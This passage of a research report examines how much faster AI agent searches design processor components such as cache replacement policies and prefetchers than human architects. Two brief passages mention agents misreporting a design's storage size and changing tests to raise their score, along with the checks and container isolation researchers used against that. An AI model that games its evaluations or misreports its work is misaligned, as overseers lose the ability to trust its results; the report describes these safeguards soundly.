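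The speedup also depends on whether it is measured in labour or calendar time. The search takes no labour, so only set-up and checking count on the agent's side. Suppose that two people worked full-time on Mockingjay for the implied 72 to 120 calendar days, or 103 to 171 working days between them. Compared with 30 working days on the agent's side, and allowing for Mockingjay's larger gain, the research speedup in labour is about 2.6 to 4.3. The same 30 days gave a speedup of 1.1 to 1.9 in calendar time. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim of "*n* times faster" without knowing the unit, and "effort", the word Gupta and colleagues use, could mean either labour or calendar time.

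The agent probably uses far more simulator time than people do. For Policy31, each of the agent's candidates ran on 19 programs with prefetching on and off, for a total of 38 simulations of up to an hour each. A thousand candidates would use up to 38,000 processor-hours, or more than four years on one core, and Gupta and colleagues write that such searches need thousands of candidates. In 18 days, one core could test about 11. The short calendar time therefore depends on a large cluster, and architects with the same cluster could have tested many more variants than they did.

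A cost in money can combine salaries, model calls and machines. METR considers money the more natural unit for comparing agents with humans and recommends including every cost, even that of running experiments. Gupta and colleagues give no cost in money for either the agent or the humans. This is probably the most important gap for a company deciding whether to run such a search, since a design that arrives four times sooner may not be worth ten times the price.

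### How well the estimate survives criticism

The creators of Hawkeye and Mockingjay gave their times from memory, probably several years after doing the work, since the papers appeared in 2016 and 2022. People can misjudge their own speed even when the work is recent. METR (2026), writing about its trials of AI coding tools, warns that programmers' own reports of large speedups can be quite unreliable. But Gupta and colleagues asked only how long a project took. That is easier to answer than how much faster it would have gone with AI, because people can partly reconstruct a project's length from deadlines and emails. If the recalled times are too long or too short by a factor of 1.5, the speedup range widens from 3–5 to 2–7.5. The creators would have had to overstate their times threefold for the low end to fall to 1, which would mean no speedup.

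Failed attempts are harder to account for. The 18 days cover a search that worked, but not the experiments with simpler seed designs or the early work that produced Policy12, whose high score came from a simulator error. The human figures leave out failures too. Nobody asked the creators of unsuccessful policies, and 14 of the 15 entries in the 2017 championship didn't win. The two omissions cancel out only if agents and humans fail about equally often, and no one has published the figures needed to check this. If an agent needed three searches in a row for every success, each success would take 54 days and the speedup would fall to between 1 and 1.7. Running the three searches in parallel would keep the time at 18 days but triple the cost.

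It's less convincing to object that the agent began with Mockingjay's source code. Human architects build on earlier designs too, and both sides' gains are measured from the previous best. There is still a difference in what the two sides made: Mockingjay introduced a new eviction rule, and the agent kept that rule and added to it. The obvious comparison is with a good architect who spends 18 days trying to improve Mockingjay's code, and the reported figures contain no such person. (How much the quality of the seed matters is something later experiments on prefetchers and branch predictors tested directly.)

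A simple comparison of rates may understate the agent's speedup, because gains get harder to find as a field matures. Economists have reported this pattern in many industries, and cache replacement is a mature field. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which existing policies come within 90% of the best possible hit rate. A 0.9-point gain in 2026 may therefore have been harder to achieve than a 1.2-point gain in 2022. But the agent had everything published since, including Mockingjay itself, in its prompt or its starting code. It also tuned its design to the same 19 programs used to score it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

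The comparison uses a tiny sample of one search and a few human projects. Gupta and colleagues don't present the range "3 to 5" as a confidence interval, and it can't reflect how much the search time would vary between runs. They note that the speed of a search differs from run to run because the prompts, the models' answers and the sampling of parent designs are all partly random. A second search for a policy like Policy31 might take 10 days or 40 days.

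An agent's measured rate of improvement can depend heavily on the baseline. Within two months, ArchAgent v2's search found a set of prefetchers 3.8% faster than its seed designs but only 0.3% faster than BertiGO, the human entry that had won the 2026 prefetching championship. Over 60 days, that is about 0.06 percentage points a day measured from the seed designs and 0.005 measured from BertiGO. Policy31 didn't have this ambiguity because its seed was also the best earlier design.

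The estimate is also dated, because ArchAgent used Gemini 2.5 models and current models are much stronger at work that a program can score. In a pre-release evaluation in September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1, itself far newer than Gemini 2.5, on tasks with verifiable results. A better model might find an equally good policy after trying fewer candidates, but each simulation would take just as long, so the speedup in calendar time should grow more slowly than the model's ability.

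Despite these objections, an agent search run on a large cluster in about 2025 produced a gain of the usual size in weeks, while human teams had needed months. The evidence for any specific speedup factor is weak, especially when the comparison includes the people who ran the search.

### The figure of "over 10×"

Gupta and colleagues also report that Policy31-Tuned, which has separate settings for each program, improved over 10 times faster than earlier human policies. This looks much stronger than a speedup of 3 to 5 times. They seem to have based the figure on the tuned version's gain over Policy31, which was 1.5 points in just under eight days, or about 0.19 points a day. That is 11 to 19 times faster than the human rates worked out above.

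This calculation leaves out the time spent on the search that produced Policy31, which the tuning depended on. Counting both searches, the agent gained about 2.4 points over Mockingjay in 26 days, or 5.5 to 9 times the human rate. That is still higher than 3 to 5 times, but the extra gain came from an easier task, adjusting existing constants for one program at a time. A like-for-like comparison would require measuring how long an architect, or an ordinary parameter-tuning program, takes to tune Mockingjay for each of the 19 programs.

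Architects haven't normally designed a separate cache policy for every program because the work would take too long for the benefit. METR researchers distinguish AI's effect on the tasks people did before, its effect on the new tasks they take up because of AI, and its effect on the value of the work. They report that these effects can differ substantially when people change what they work on. Tuning a cache for each program is one of these new tasks. An agent may do it much faster than a person would, but the benefit may still be small because hardly anyone was going to do it by hand.

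### Giving humans and agents the same budget

The most direct remedy is to test humans and agents at the same time under the same conditions. METR's RE-Bench did this for AI research by giving human experts and AI agents the same tasks and matched time budgets. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because the agents it tested are several generations old. METR still cites it to show that agents lead on small time budgets but gain less than humans do from larger ones. In its survey of metrics, METR says this pattern holds for most tasks today but could change.

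For cache replacement, an experiment like this would give several architects and an agent the same copy of Mockingjay, the same simulator and the same share of a cluster, and then record everyone's best design as the days pass. The results might look like these invented ones, in points gained over Mockingjay:

| Days | Agent | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 70 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
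| 120 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The agent is 3.9 times faster than the humans at reaching a gain of 0.9 points (70 days divided by 18). It never reaches 1.4 points, so it has no speedup at that target. The table also shows a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of target, which is the largest time budget at which the agent still matches or beats the humans. Here it lies between 70 and 120 days. METR calls this measure the expenditure horizon when the budget is in money. In July 2026 its researchers applied it to NanoGPT, a task in which contestants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

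Cost is the main obstacle. A few hours of an expert's time are affordable, but four months of several architects' time is a lot to ask with no guarantee of a publishable design. A shorter experiment would cost less, but it would favour the agent if its lead is largest at the start.

### Randomised trials

Studies with matched budgets compare agents with people, but most architects who use agents will work alongside them. For these architects, the relevant speedup is how much faster people work with AI than without it. The standard way to measure this is to randomly assign whether people can use AI.

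METR ran a randomized trial with programmers in early 2025. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. This design avoids several problems in the ArchAgent estimate because the same people worked in both conditions, in the same months and on similar tasks, and nobody had to remember how long a project had taken years before.

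When METR repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, the design began to break down. For developers who had also been in the original study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, which is a speedup of about 1.2 times. For new recruits the reduction was 4%. Both intervals included no effect. METR regards these numbers as unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. These are exactly the tasks on which the measured speedup would have been largest. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which can't have helped.)

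Timing tasks also became harder, because developers started an agent and worked on something else until it finished, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. The problem would be worse in architecture, where an agent's search runs for days with nobody watching. Researchers running a trial would have to decide in advance whether to count only the time the architect spends on the task or all the time from start to finish.

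The latest version avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave every participant eight hours of active human time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times faster. This speedup compares the human working hours needed to reach an equal gain, and the task resembles cache design in that a program can score every attempt.

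The pilot compares one model with another. It included no people working without AI, so it can't be used to measure the speedup over them. In principle, such comparisons could be chained, with each new model measured against the last, but errors would build up and the chain would still need to start from a measurement without AI.

An eight-hour version for architects looks feasible. Participants could use an older or a newer model to try to improve a replacement policy, then submit it for scoring on programs they hadn't seen. If each evaluation took up to an hour, as in the search for Policy31, they would get only about eight rounds of feedback. The organisers would therefore need shorter traces or a clock that stops while the simulator runs.

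Speed may also be the wrong outcome to measure. In a survey of technical workers in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time tasks take, and value, meaning what the workers, their teams or their managers would find valuable. The two can easily differ for a replacement policy. An agent could take less time than a human to produce a version that scores 0.5% higher in simulation, but that version has no value if it is too complicated to build.

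### Keeping records in a championship

Architects already hold contests in which everyone works on the same problem, so they could measure research speedup fairly easily if entrants recorded their effort. The 2026 prefetching championship provided nearly everything such a study needs. It gave entrants training programs, fixed storage limits and strong baseline designs, and it ranked the entries on withheld programs. Gonzalez and colleagues evaluated their agent's prefetchers under the same rules. Their paper reports the agent's search time but no development time for BertiGO, so we can't tell whether the agent was faster than BertiGO's human designers.

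Writing on Computer Architecture Today, Reddi proposes that papers on AI-assisted designs should record what the agent could see and change, how much simulator feedback it used, and which candidates the researchers rejected. Competitions could also limit the number of simulator runs and set rules for when to stop. Reddi wants to help other groups judge whether a result is sound, but the same records would also provide much of the information needed to measure speed. They would still need to include the hours each person worked, the money spent on models and machines, and the date each version reached its score.

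Other fields have begun to collect such data. METR's *Notes* include a study from April 2026 that sorts contributions to the public NanoGPT contest into human and agent work. Another, from February, uses 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent to put an upper bound on the productivity gain. Transcripts and simulator logs are better evidence than memory because software records the work as it happens.

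Teams would have to register before they began, so that abandoned attempts by both agents and humans stayed in the data. Registration wouldn't make the two groups comparable, since teams with more money or experience might be more likely to use agents, and a fast result could then reflect the team rather than the agent. To address this, organisers could offer agent access to a random half of the teams that wanted it. With 15 entries, as in 2017, this would leave seven or eight teams in each group. Organisers could probably detect a threefold difference in development time with that many teams, but would almost certainly miss a difference of 20%.

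## Results for prefetchers and branch predictors

A replacement policy makes one kind of decision at one cache level, so ArchAgent's success with replacement policies might not carry over to other components. Two studies from 2026 tested this. In April, Blasberg and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced Agentic Architect, a system similar to ArchAgent, and ran it on replacement policies, prefetchers and branch predictors. In August, Gonzalez and colleagues published ArchAgent v2, which designed prefetchers for three cache levels under the rules of the Fourth Data Prefetching Championship. Both groups improved on their seed designs, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the component, the programs and the seed.

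### The championship and BertiGO

The championship took place in Sydney in February 2026. Entrants could write one prefetcher for each cache level, with at most 32 KB of storage at the first level, 128 KB at the second and 256 KB at the last. According to DPC4, the contest's site, the organisers ran every entry on three simulated processors: one core with fast memory, one core with memory a sixth as fast, and four cores sharing the fast memory. Bad predictions slow a program more when memory is slow, because a useless prefetch can delay data that the program is waiting for. The score is the cube root of the product of the three speedups, according to *Emender*, the slides by Chen, Zhang and colleagues for an entry from Tsinghua University.

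Entries had to beat a baseline that already prefetched well. Its first-level cache used Berti, which learns how far ahead to fetch. Suppose an instruction reads blocks 20, 23, 25 and 29. If requesting block 29 when the program reaches block 25 is too late, Berti can learn to request it at block 20, nine blocks ahead. The second-level cache used Pythia, which tries different prefetch distances and learns from rewards for accurate and timely prefetches. The last-level cache had no prefetcher.

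BertiGO, designed by Singh, Navarro-Torres and Ros, won. *Pushing the Limits of the Berti Prefetcher* describes how they first replaced the organisers' 2019 version of Berti with an improved 2022 version that two of them had helped to write. This gained 4.65% on one core with fast memory. They then added a filter that blocks requests for data already in the cache, and let Berti's predictions depend on the last four instruction addresses as well as the current one. These changes raised the gain to 9.6%, and smaller additions at the other two levels brought it to 10.4%. Nearly half of the total gain therefore came from the 2022 version of Berti.

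### Evolving one cache level at a time

The original ArchAgent made little progress on this problem. Three prefetchers involve far more design choices than one replacement policy, and each has to decide both what to fetch and when. The prefetchers also interfere with one another. If an edit lets the first-level prefetcher fetch blocks that the second-level one used to fetch, the second level may waste bandwidth on duplicates. A good edit can therefore lower the total score, and the search is likely to discard it. Feedback was also slow, since evaluating one change could take 12 hours or more.

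Gonzalez and colleagues therefore changed one level at a time, in what they call a cascade:

1. Evolve the first-level prefetcher from Berti, with the baseline's designs at the other levels.
2. When the gains level off, freeze the best first-level design and evolve the second-level prefetcher from Pythia.
3. Freeze both designs and evolve a last-level prefetcher.
4. Evolve all three together on one core, starting from the best results so far.
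5. Add four-core simulations and continue.

With the other levels frozen, any change in the score comes from the level under test. The order also directs most of the search to the first level, where prefetching helps most and where BertiGO's gains mainly came from. The stages overlapped, and software inserted the best designs from the single-level runs into the prompts of the combined runs at random intervals.

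Four-core simulations were so slow that the researchers left them until the end. In step 4, they counted the slow-memory configuration twice in the score as a faster substitute. The bandwidth per core is similar, since four cores sharing 4,800 million transfers per second get 1,200 million each, compared with 800 million in the slow-memory configuration. But a one-core simulation can't show how one program's prefetches slow down programs on other cores.

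### Checking storage during the search

ChampSim doesn't calculate how much hardware a design would need. ArchAgent v2 requires every prefetcher to include a function that returns its size in bytes. It rejects any candidate over the limit before running a full evaluation, which saves time and steers the search away from large designs.

The sizes refer to hardware, not to C++ variables. One table in the final design has 512 entries of 20 bits each, or 1.25 KB. C++ has no standard 20-bit type, so a program would normally use 32 bits per entry, or 2 KB in total. The researchers allowed the smaller count only if the code cleared the unused bits on every write, since otherwise a design could store more information than it declared.

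The check can miss storage because the language model writes the size function as well as the design, so it could add a table and not count it. Gonzalez and colleagues warned in the prompt that they would reject false reports. They also used language models to check that changes to the design and the size function matched, and they checked the final sizes by hand. The finished design needs 31.1 KB, 110.0 KB and 230.3 KB at the three levels, all within the limits. Its total of 371 KB is 40% more than BertiGO's 265 KB.

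### What 12,000 candidates produced

The first and longest run, which evolved only the first-level prefetcher, evaluated over 12,000 candidates. About half contributed nothing, because they didn't compile, performed badly or led to no improvement. The best score kept rising during the run but the average candidate stayed close to the baseline, so the search advanced by keeping rare good designs.

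The 4% jump around days 20 to 30 came from combining designs that had developed separately. The prompt for the new design included three other designs from different groups in the database. One checked whether two predictors agreed before it issued a prefetch, and sent uncertain prefetches to a larger cache where they would do less harm. Another used more of the program's recent path to look up its predictions, and the third temporarily blocked duplicate requests.

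Some single edits produced larger gains over the designs they modified, up to 11.0%. The edit with the largest gain adjusted how far ahead the prefetcher looked based on how quickly the processor was completing instructions. These gains can't be added together, because an edit may improve a poor design without making it the best one. Scores also sometimes fell from one ancestor of the winning design to the next before rising.

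### A narrow win over BertiGO

The final design's 3.8% gain over the baseline and 0.3% lead over BertiGO were measured on the championship's evaluation traces. The table compares these figures with the results two human teams reported for the traces available before the deadline.

| Design and traces | One core, fast memory | One core, slow memory | Four cores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertiGO, disclosed traces | 10.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 4.9% |
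| Emender, some of the disclosed traces | 6.6% | 2.0% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| BertiGO, evaluation traces | – | 2.6% | – | about 3.5% |
| ArchAgent v2, evaluation traces | – | 4.6% | – | 3.8% |

The agent's largest advantage was with slow memory, where it beat BertiGO by about 2%. The scoring formula implies that its lead with fast memory was around half a percent. On four cores, it lost by about 1.5%.

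The agent's four-core loss to BertiGO is worse than it looks, because Singh and colleagues had put little work into that configuration. They switched off several of their additions when more than one core was active, left multi-core optimisation to future work, and found no gain over the baseline in their own test. If BertiGO also gained nothing on the evaluation traces, the agent's design was slower than the baseline there.

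Emender shows that people could do better on four cores, at least on some traces. Chen and colleagues added a rule that finds the core issuing the most useless prefetches and throttles it, which improved the four-core result by 2.6% using 64 bytes of storage. The rule helped less on the official evaluation traces, where the programs running together were more alike.

The choice of traces also affects the 0.3%. The organisers evaluated entries on the disclosed traces plus a hidden set, which Chen and colleagues report raised the share of Google data-centre traces from 32% to 59%. BertiGO had gained only 0.2% on Google traces with fast memory, compared with 30.3% on AI programs, so the larger share of Google traces probably explains much of its drop from 4.9% to about 3.5%. On one core, the agent's design beat BertiGO on the Google and graph-processing traces, but its results on AI and SPEC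 programs were mixed. With fewer Google traces, BertiGO might have stayed ahead.

The two sides also competed under slightly different conditions. Human entrants had to submit before the organisers released the hidden traces. Gonzalez and colleagues kept those traces out of their search, but they don't say how many finished designs they tested on them. Choosing the best of several could produce a lead of a few tenths of a percent. However, the search had a worse starting point, the 2019 version of Berti.

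### How long the human entrants had

Singh and colleagues don't say how long BertiGO took to design, and the contest's dates give only a rough idea. Entries were due on 21 December 2025, after a one-week extension, but the opening date is less clear. Tao (2025), in *HPCA 2026*, invited workshop proposals for the conference that hosted the championship, with decisions due on 17 October. If the organisers opened the contest right after that decision, entrants had about nine weeks. The previous contest had a similar schedule. IEEE TCCA's *Third Data Prefetching Championship (Workshop with ISCA-2019)* (2019), posted on 15 February that year, gave a deadline of 3 May, 11 weeks later.

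The window of 9 to 11 weeks was about as long as the agent's search, which took up to two months. Both sides started from the same baseline and ended with nearly the same score. The championship therefore provides no evidence of a calendar-time speedup like the three- to fivefold one that Gupta and colleagues estimated for cache replacement.

It also doesn't show that the speedup was 1. Singh and colleagues may have worked on BertiGO for only part of the window, and all three also worked on a second entry, the Entangling Data Prefetcher. But their work began long before the contest. Ros described the original prefetcher in *Berti* for the 2019 championship, and the 2022 version supplied much of BertiGO's gain. The agent was no faster than the humans if one counts only the weeks before the deadline, but many times faster if one includes the earlier years of work.

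The agent could also try far more designs. Chen and colleagues needed about a day to fully evaluate one combination of prefetchers, so they ran most of their comparisons on 1% of each trace. Running full evaluations one after another, they would have finished about 65 in nine weeks. ArchAgent v2 evaluated over 12,000 candidates in its first run, also on shortened traces.

### Agentic Architect's results on three components

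Blasberg and colleagues ran much smaller searches of 100 iterations each, usually with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model, and tested the results on 11 programs from SPEC 2006 and SPEC 2017. They used two existing evolutionary frameworks, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, which differ mainly in how they choose designs to modify. The table shows the best result for each component. The gain over the seed is calculated by dividing the two scores.

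| Component | Compared with | Seed | Seed's speedup | Evolved design's speedup | Gain over seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache replacement | LRU | Mockingjay | 1.056× | 1.062× | 0.6% |
| Prefetching | no prefetching | VA/AMPM Lite | 1.59× | 1.76× | 10.7% |
| Branch prediction | Bimodal | Hashed Perceptron | 1.085× | 1.100× | 1.4% |

(Blasberg and colleagues subtract the prefetchers' scores and report a 17% gain.)

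The prefetcher's gain is the largest by far, but its seed was also the easiest to improve. VA/AMPM Lite needs only 3 KB of storage and keeps a map of recently used blocks in each page. The search expanded it to 87 KB and added five more ways of predicting addresses. ArchAgent v2 had to improve on Berti and Pythia working together, which left less to gain. Blasberg and colleagues did test newer prefetchers, including Berti and Pythia, but their best published competitor was SMS, a 2006 design, at 1.55×, which is lower than their own seed. This ranking is unusual, so the 10.7% may reflect their simulated processor and choice of programs as much as the agent's ability.

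The branch predictor's 1.4% gain comes almost entirely from one program, gobmk, which plays the board game Go. Its IPC rose from 1.031 to 1.182, and its mispredictions fell by 39%. Averaged over 11 programs, that IPC increase alone gives a gain of about 1.25%. The seed relies on the recent outcomes of all branches together and misses patterns in the history of a single branch. The search added tables that record those patterns, which are common in gobmk.

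Fewer mispredictions don't always make a program faster. On another program, wrf, the evolved predictor cut them by a factor of 3.5 with no gain in IPC, because branches weren't what was slowing the program down. Blasberg and colleagues had allowed for this in their scoring function for branch predictors:

score = IPC × 10,000 − mispredictions per thousand instructions × 200

On gobmk, the higher IPC added 1,510 points, and the fall in mispredictions from 8.53 to 5.20 per thousand instructions added 666. A predictor could raise its score by only reducing mispredictions, but the same improvement in IPC is usually worth more.

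Each evaluation took 1,800 to 1,910 seconds with the prompt that produced the best branch predictor, so 100 evaluations run in sequence would take about 51 hours. That is a short time to improve a mature component, but Blasberg and colleagues didn't measure how long an architect would need to make the same change. Their study, like ArchAgent v2, therefore gives no figure for research speedup.

### What the model, prompt and seed contribute

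To compare language models, Blasberg and colleagues gave four of them the same task, improving Mockingjay in 100 iterations. They ran each model once.

| Model | Final policy's speedup over LRU | Change from Mockingjay (1.056×) | Failed iterations | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.062× | +0.6% | 0% | $65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.057× | +0.1% | 34% | $4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.052× | −0.4% | 26% | $21 |
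| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.052× | −0.4% | 0% | $16 |

Two of the four searches produced a policy worse than the one they started with. This can happen because the search selects policies on a few training programs, while the final test covers all 11. With AdaEvolve in place of OpenEvolve, even Opus 4.6 reached only 1.048×. The published 1.062× is the best of several attempts, so anyone paying for a single run should expect less. The costs are very small compared with an architect's salary, but they cover the language model and not the simulations.

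Blasberg and colleagues also compared a full prompt, which names published techniques, with a minimal one that only describes the problem. The minimal prompt did slightly better for branch prediction (1.100× against 1.096×) and cache replacement (1.053× against 1.049×). They suggest that naming techniques keeps the model close to known designs and leads it to write complicated code. With the full prompt, 61% of the replacement policies ran so slowly that their evaluations timed out. However, the advice to keep prompts minimal is based on small differences, and the study's best replacement policy and best prefetcher both came from full prompts.

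The starting design seems to matter more. OpenEvolve improved Mockingjay from 1.056× to 1.062×, but SHiP only from 1.049× to 1.050×. AdaEvolve raised SHiP to 1.053×, still below unmodified Mockingjay. Blasberg and colleagues conclude that evolution can refine a design's central mechanism but can't make up for a weak one.

That conclusion probably holds for searches of 100 iterations, but the results of longer searches contradict it. On Google's traces, the first ArchAgent started from Mockingjay, removed its central mechanism and ended up with something close to SHiP. ArchAgent v2 started from the 2019 version of Berti and still outperformed a human design based on the 2022 version. A search that tries thousands of candidates has time to move far from its seed. A good seed may therefore mostly reduce the number of simulations needed, which matters a great deal to a group without Google's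 computers.

### Held-out programs and storage

Blasberg and colleagues kept some of the 11 programs out of each search and used them to test whether the gains carried over:

| Evolved design | Speedup measured against | Training programs | Held-out programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement policy | LRU | 1.13× | 1.004× |
| Prefetcher | no prefetching | 1.74× | 1.77× |
| Branch predictor | apparently its seed | 1.023× | 1.001× |

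The prefetcher generalised to the held-out programs. The search used only three programs, but their memory behaviour was very different. One read data at regular steps, one followed chains of pointers, and one streamed through large arrays. Most of the held-out programs mix these patterns, and the evolved prefetcher can switch between prediction methods as a program runs.

The replacement policy looks badly overfitted, but the comparison with LRU makes this hard to judge. Its gains come mostly from two programs, mcf (1.12×) and xalancbmk (1.49×), where the choice of policy matters most. Mockingjay would probably also gain little over LRU on the held-out programs, since several of them don't depend much on the cache. A better test would compare the evolved policy with Mockingjay on held-out programs that depend more on the cache. So far, there is almost no evidence of an improvement outside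 the training programs.

Choosing training programs by how much they respond to the policy can worsen results. When Blasberg and colleagues replaced gcc with xalancbmk in a training set, performance on the full benchmark fell by 4%. Gains on xalancbmk were so large that the search specialised in it at the expense of other programs. Blasberg and colleagues recommend choosing programs with varied access patterns instead.

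Storage is an even bigger problem for the replacement policy, which takes up 783 KB to manage a cache of only 2 MB. Mockingjay takes up 168 KB by the same count. A manufacturer could use the extra 615 KB to make the cache 30% larger, which might well help more than a 0.6% better policy. Blasberg and colleagues don't test that alternative. The other two designs are more reasonable in size. The branch predictor doubled to 128 KB, and the prefetcher takes up 87 KB, less than their figure of 103 KB for Berti.

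Blasberg and colleagues' storage counts for the human designs seem high. Mockingjay fits in 31.91 KB, and BertiGO's first-level prefetcher, which contains an enlarged Berti and a filter, needs just under 30 KB. Blasberg and colleagues may have counted C++ variables at full size, a mistake that ArchAgent v2's masking rule prevents. If they overcounted Mockingjay and the evolved replacement policy by the same factor, the evolved policy would need about 149 KB, still more than four times the 32 KB limit of the 2017 championship. Storage wasn't part of the search's score, so smaller designs gained no advantage.

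### Known parts in new combinations

Both groups examined their evolved designs for new ideas and found few. Blasberg and colleagues write that the individual parts match published techniques and that the designs are new in how they coordinate those parts. Their searches usually kept the seed's central mechanism, then added other predictors and rules for choosing among them while the program runs. For example, the evolved prefetcher checks its six prediction methods every 256 accesses and temporarily turns off those that are performing poorly.

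Gonzalez and colleagues describe the novelty of their prefetchers as "limited". One of the newer parts is the last-level cache prefetcher, which counts how many different step sizes appear among recent misses. It fetches ahead at regular steps if there are few, and replays a recorded sequence of earlier misses if there are many. Older designs switched methods using simpler counts of hits and misses.

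The human entries fit much the same description. A summary of the eight prefetchers presented at the championship, on Computer Architecture Today, lists filters for redundant requests, limits based on memory bandwidth, and combinations of several prediction methods. ArchAgent v2's design has all of these. BertiGO also combines known parts, but one method it uses was first developed for cache replacement. This method runs competing versions of a policy on separate parts of the cache and then keeps the best one. Singh and colleagues believe nobody had used it for prefetchers before.

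Blasberg and colleagues say that their branch predictor search, which started from a simpler predictor and a score, independently rediscovered two published designs, TAGE-SC-L and the multiperspective perceptron. "Independently" seems too strong, since both designs were probably in the language model's training data. Recalling a suitable technique and making it work inside another design is still useful. But the reported 1.4% lead is over Hashed Perceptron, not over the two designs the search drew on, so it doesn't show that the combination beats them.

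How much this lack of novelty matters depends on the purpose of the research. In a keynote at the championship, which Computer Architecture Today also summarises, Leeor Peled of Huawei argued that academics shouldn't necessarily try to beat the best existing prefetchers, because those often reflect years of fine-tuning. He would rather see interesting new concepts that others can improve later, even if they perform worse at first. The agents in these two studies did nearly the opposite by improving the scores of existing concepts. A search that keeps designs for scoring well tends to discard promising ideas that need years of work before they outperform existing ones.

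## How simulator speed limits the pace

A search must wait for simulations to finish before it can evaluate an edit, and processor simulations are slow. Gupta and colleagues report that ChampSim can take over 12 hours to simulate one billion instructions of a SPEC 2006 program, even on a fast server, which is about 23,000 instructions a second. A 3 GHz processor that completes one instruction per cycle needs a third of a second for the same work, so the simulation is about 130,000 times slower.

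ChampSim uses only one core of the machine it runs on, however many cores it simulates. Multi-core simulations therefore take even longer, often two to four days. Real programs also run for far more than a billion instructions. At 23,000 instructions a second, simulating 100 billion of them would take 50 days.

### Rounds and candidates

A simple model shows what these run times mean for a search:

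rounds = search time ÷ time per evaluation

candidates = rounds × evaluations running in parallel

A round here is one step from a parent design to a scored child. AlphaEvolve needs a design's score before it can decide whether to build on that design, even though it doesn't work in strict batches. A design that is ten successful edits away from its seed therefore takes at least ten rounds.

The search for Policy31 lasted 18 days, or 432 hours. The table shows how many rounds and candidates fit into that time.

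| Evaluation | Time per evaluation | Rounds in 18 days | Candidates, 10 in parallel | Candidates, 100 in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million instructions, one core | 1 hour | 432 | 4,320 | 43,200 |
| 1 billion instructions, one core | 12 hours | 36 | 360 | 3,600 |
| Multi-core | 3 days | 6 | 60 | 600 |

Each Policy31 candidate needed 38 simulations, so evaluating 10 candidates in parallel takes 380 processor cores. If each evaluation took 12 hours, a cluster of 4,560 cores could still test 4,320 candidates in 18 days. But only 36 rounds would fit in that time, so the final design could be at most 36 edits away from the seed, compared with 432 if each evaluation took one hour. More machines don't add rounds, because the edits in each round depend on the scores from the previous one.

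More candidates per round help, but with diminishing returns. If the candidates' scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 10 would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would average 2.5, and the best of 1,000 would average 3.2. Extra rounds help more than extra candidates per round as long as the search can keep building on earlier gains.

A faster language model hardly changes any of this. Suppose the model takes 3 minutes to write a policy and the simulations take 60. A model ten times faster would shorten the round from 63 minutes to 60.3, a gain of about 4%. A simulator ten times faster would shorten it to 9 minutes and allow seven times as many rounds. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. (A better model is a different matter, because it might need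 fewer rounds.)

Slow evaluation may also affect what kinds of designs a search finds. Gupta and colleagues argue that a search with few evaluations leaves less room to try risky ideas, which often fail but occasionally lead to new kinds of designs.

### Running the loop on many machines

Research groups without Google's infrastructure have to build their own system for running thousands of simulations. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), released in June, is an open-source framework for this. An architect writes the loop as a Python program whose steps can include simulators, chip-design tools, coding agents and AlphaEvolve. Each step declares what it needs, such as a particular type of hardware, and CHIA sends it to an available machine in the laboratory or the cloud. CHIA can also keep the agents and the tests in separate software containers, so that an agent can't change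 the tests to raise its score.

Long runs on many machines get interrupted, and ChampSim can't save its progress. Suppose a simulation takes three days and is interrupted at random, once every three days on average. If it had to start over each time, it would take 5.2 days on average to finish. With hourly checkpoints, it would take slightly more than three days. Checkpoints would therefore help most with long validation runs and multi-core simulations, and very little with the one-hour runs used during a search.

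CHIA solves part of this problem. It reruns tasks from failed machines and stores the results of completed steps, so a restarted loop can skip them. In one experiment, a typing error disabled the feature that helps a stalled search find new directions, and the first sign of the error appeared four hours later. With the stored results, researchers can fix such an error and continue from where it appeared. CHIA doesn't add checkpoints inside ChampSim, though, so an interrupted simulation still has to start over.

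Cui and colleagues didn't use CHIA to search for a new cache policy, but they report timings for other tasks. In November, Hermida-Rivera, Toubes and colleagues, from the same Berkeley group, repeated one of these tasks with an improved loop (*BOOMerang*, 2026).

| Study | Agents' task | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIA | make a simulator match a processor design | 202 | about 10.5 days |
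| CHIA | shorten the slowest path in a processor design | 14 | under 5 days |
| BOOMerang | make a simulator match the same processor design | 41 | 2 days |

BOOMerang's iterations took 2.85 hours on average, and up to three ran at once. The loop completed 41 iterations in two days, but only about 17 could have run one after another in that time.

Most of the computing in these projects went into testing. When agents used CHIA to add new instructions to a processor, checking the result against a reference simulator took between half and two-thirds of the machine time. Generating the tests took most of the rest.

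In a second BOOMerang loop, agents translated 73 simulated features into hardware code, using 624 hours of agent time and 330,301 core-hours of computing. Eight translations ran side by side for about ten days. If all eight were always running, they took 1,920 hours in total, and agents were active for no more than a third of that time. The language models cost about $110 per feature, and the computing would have cost another $181 per feature at an assumed 4 cents per core-hour.

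Cui and colleagues conclude that "parallelism alone is not enough" and call for shorter benchmarks and faster ways to simulate and verify designs.

### Shorter traces and sampling

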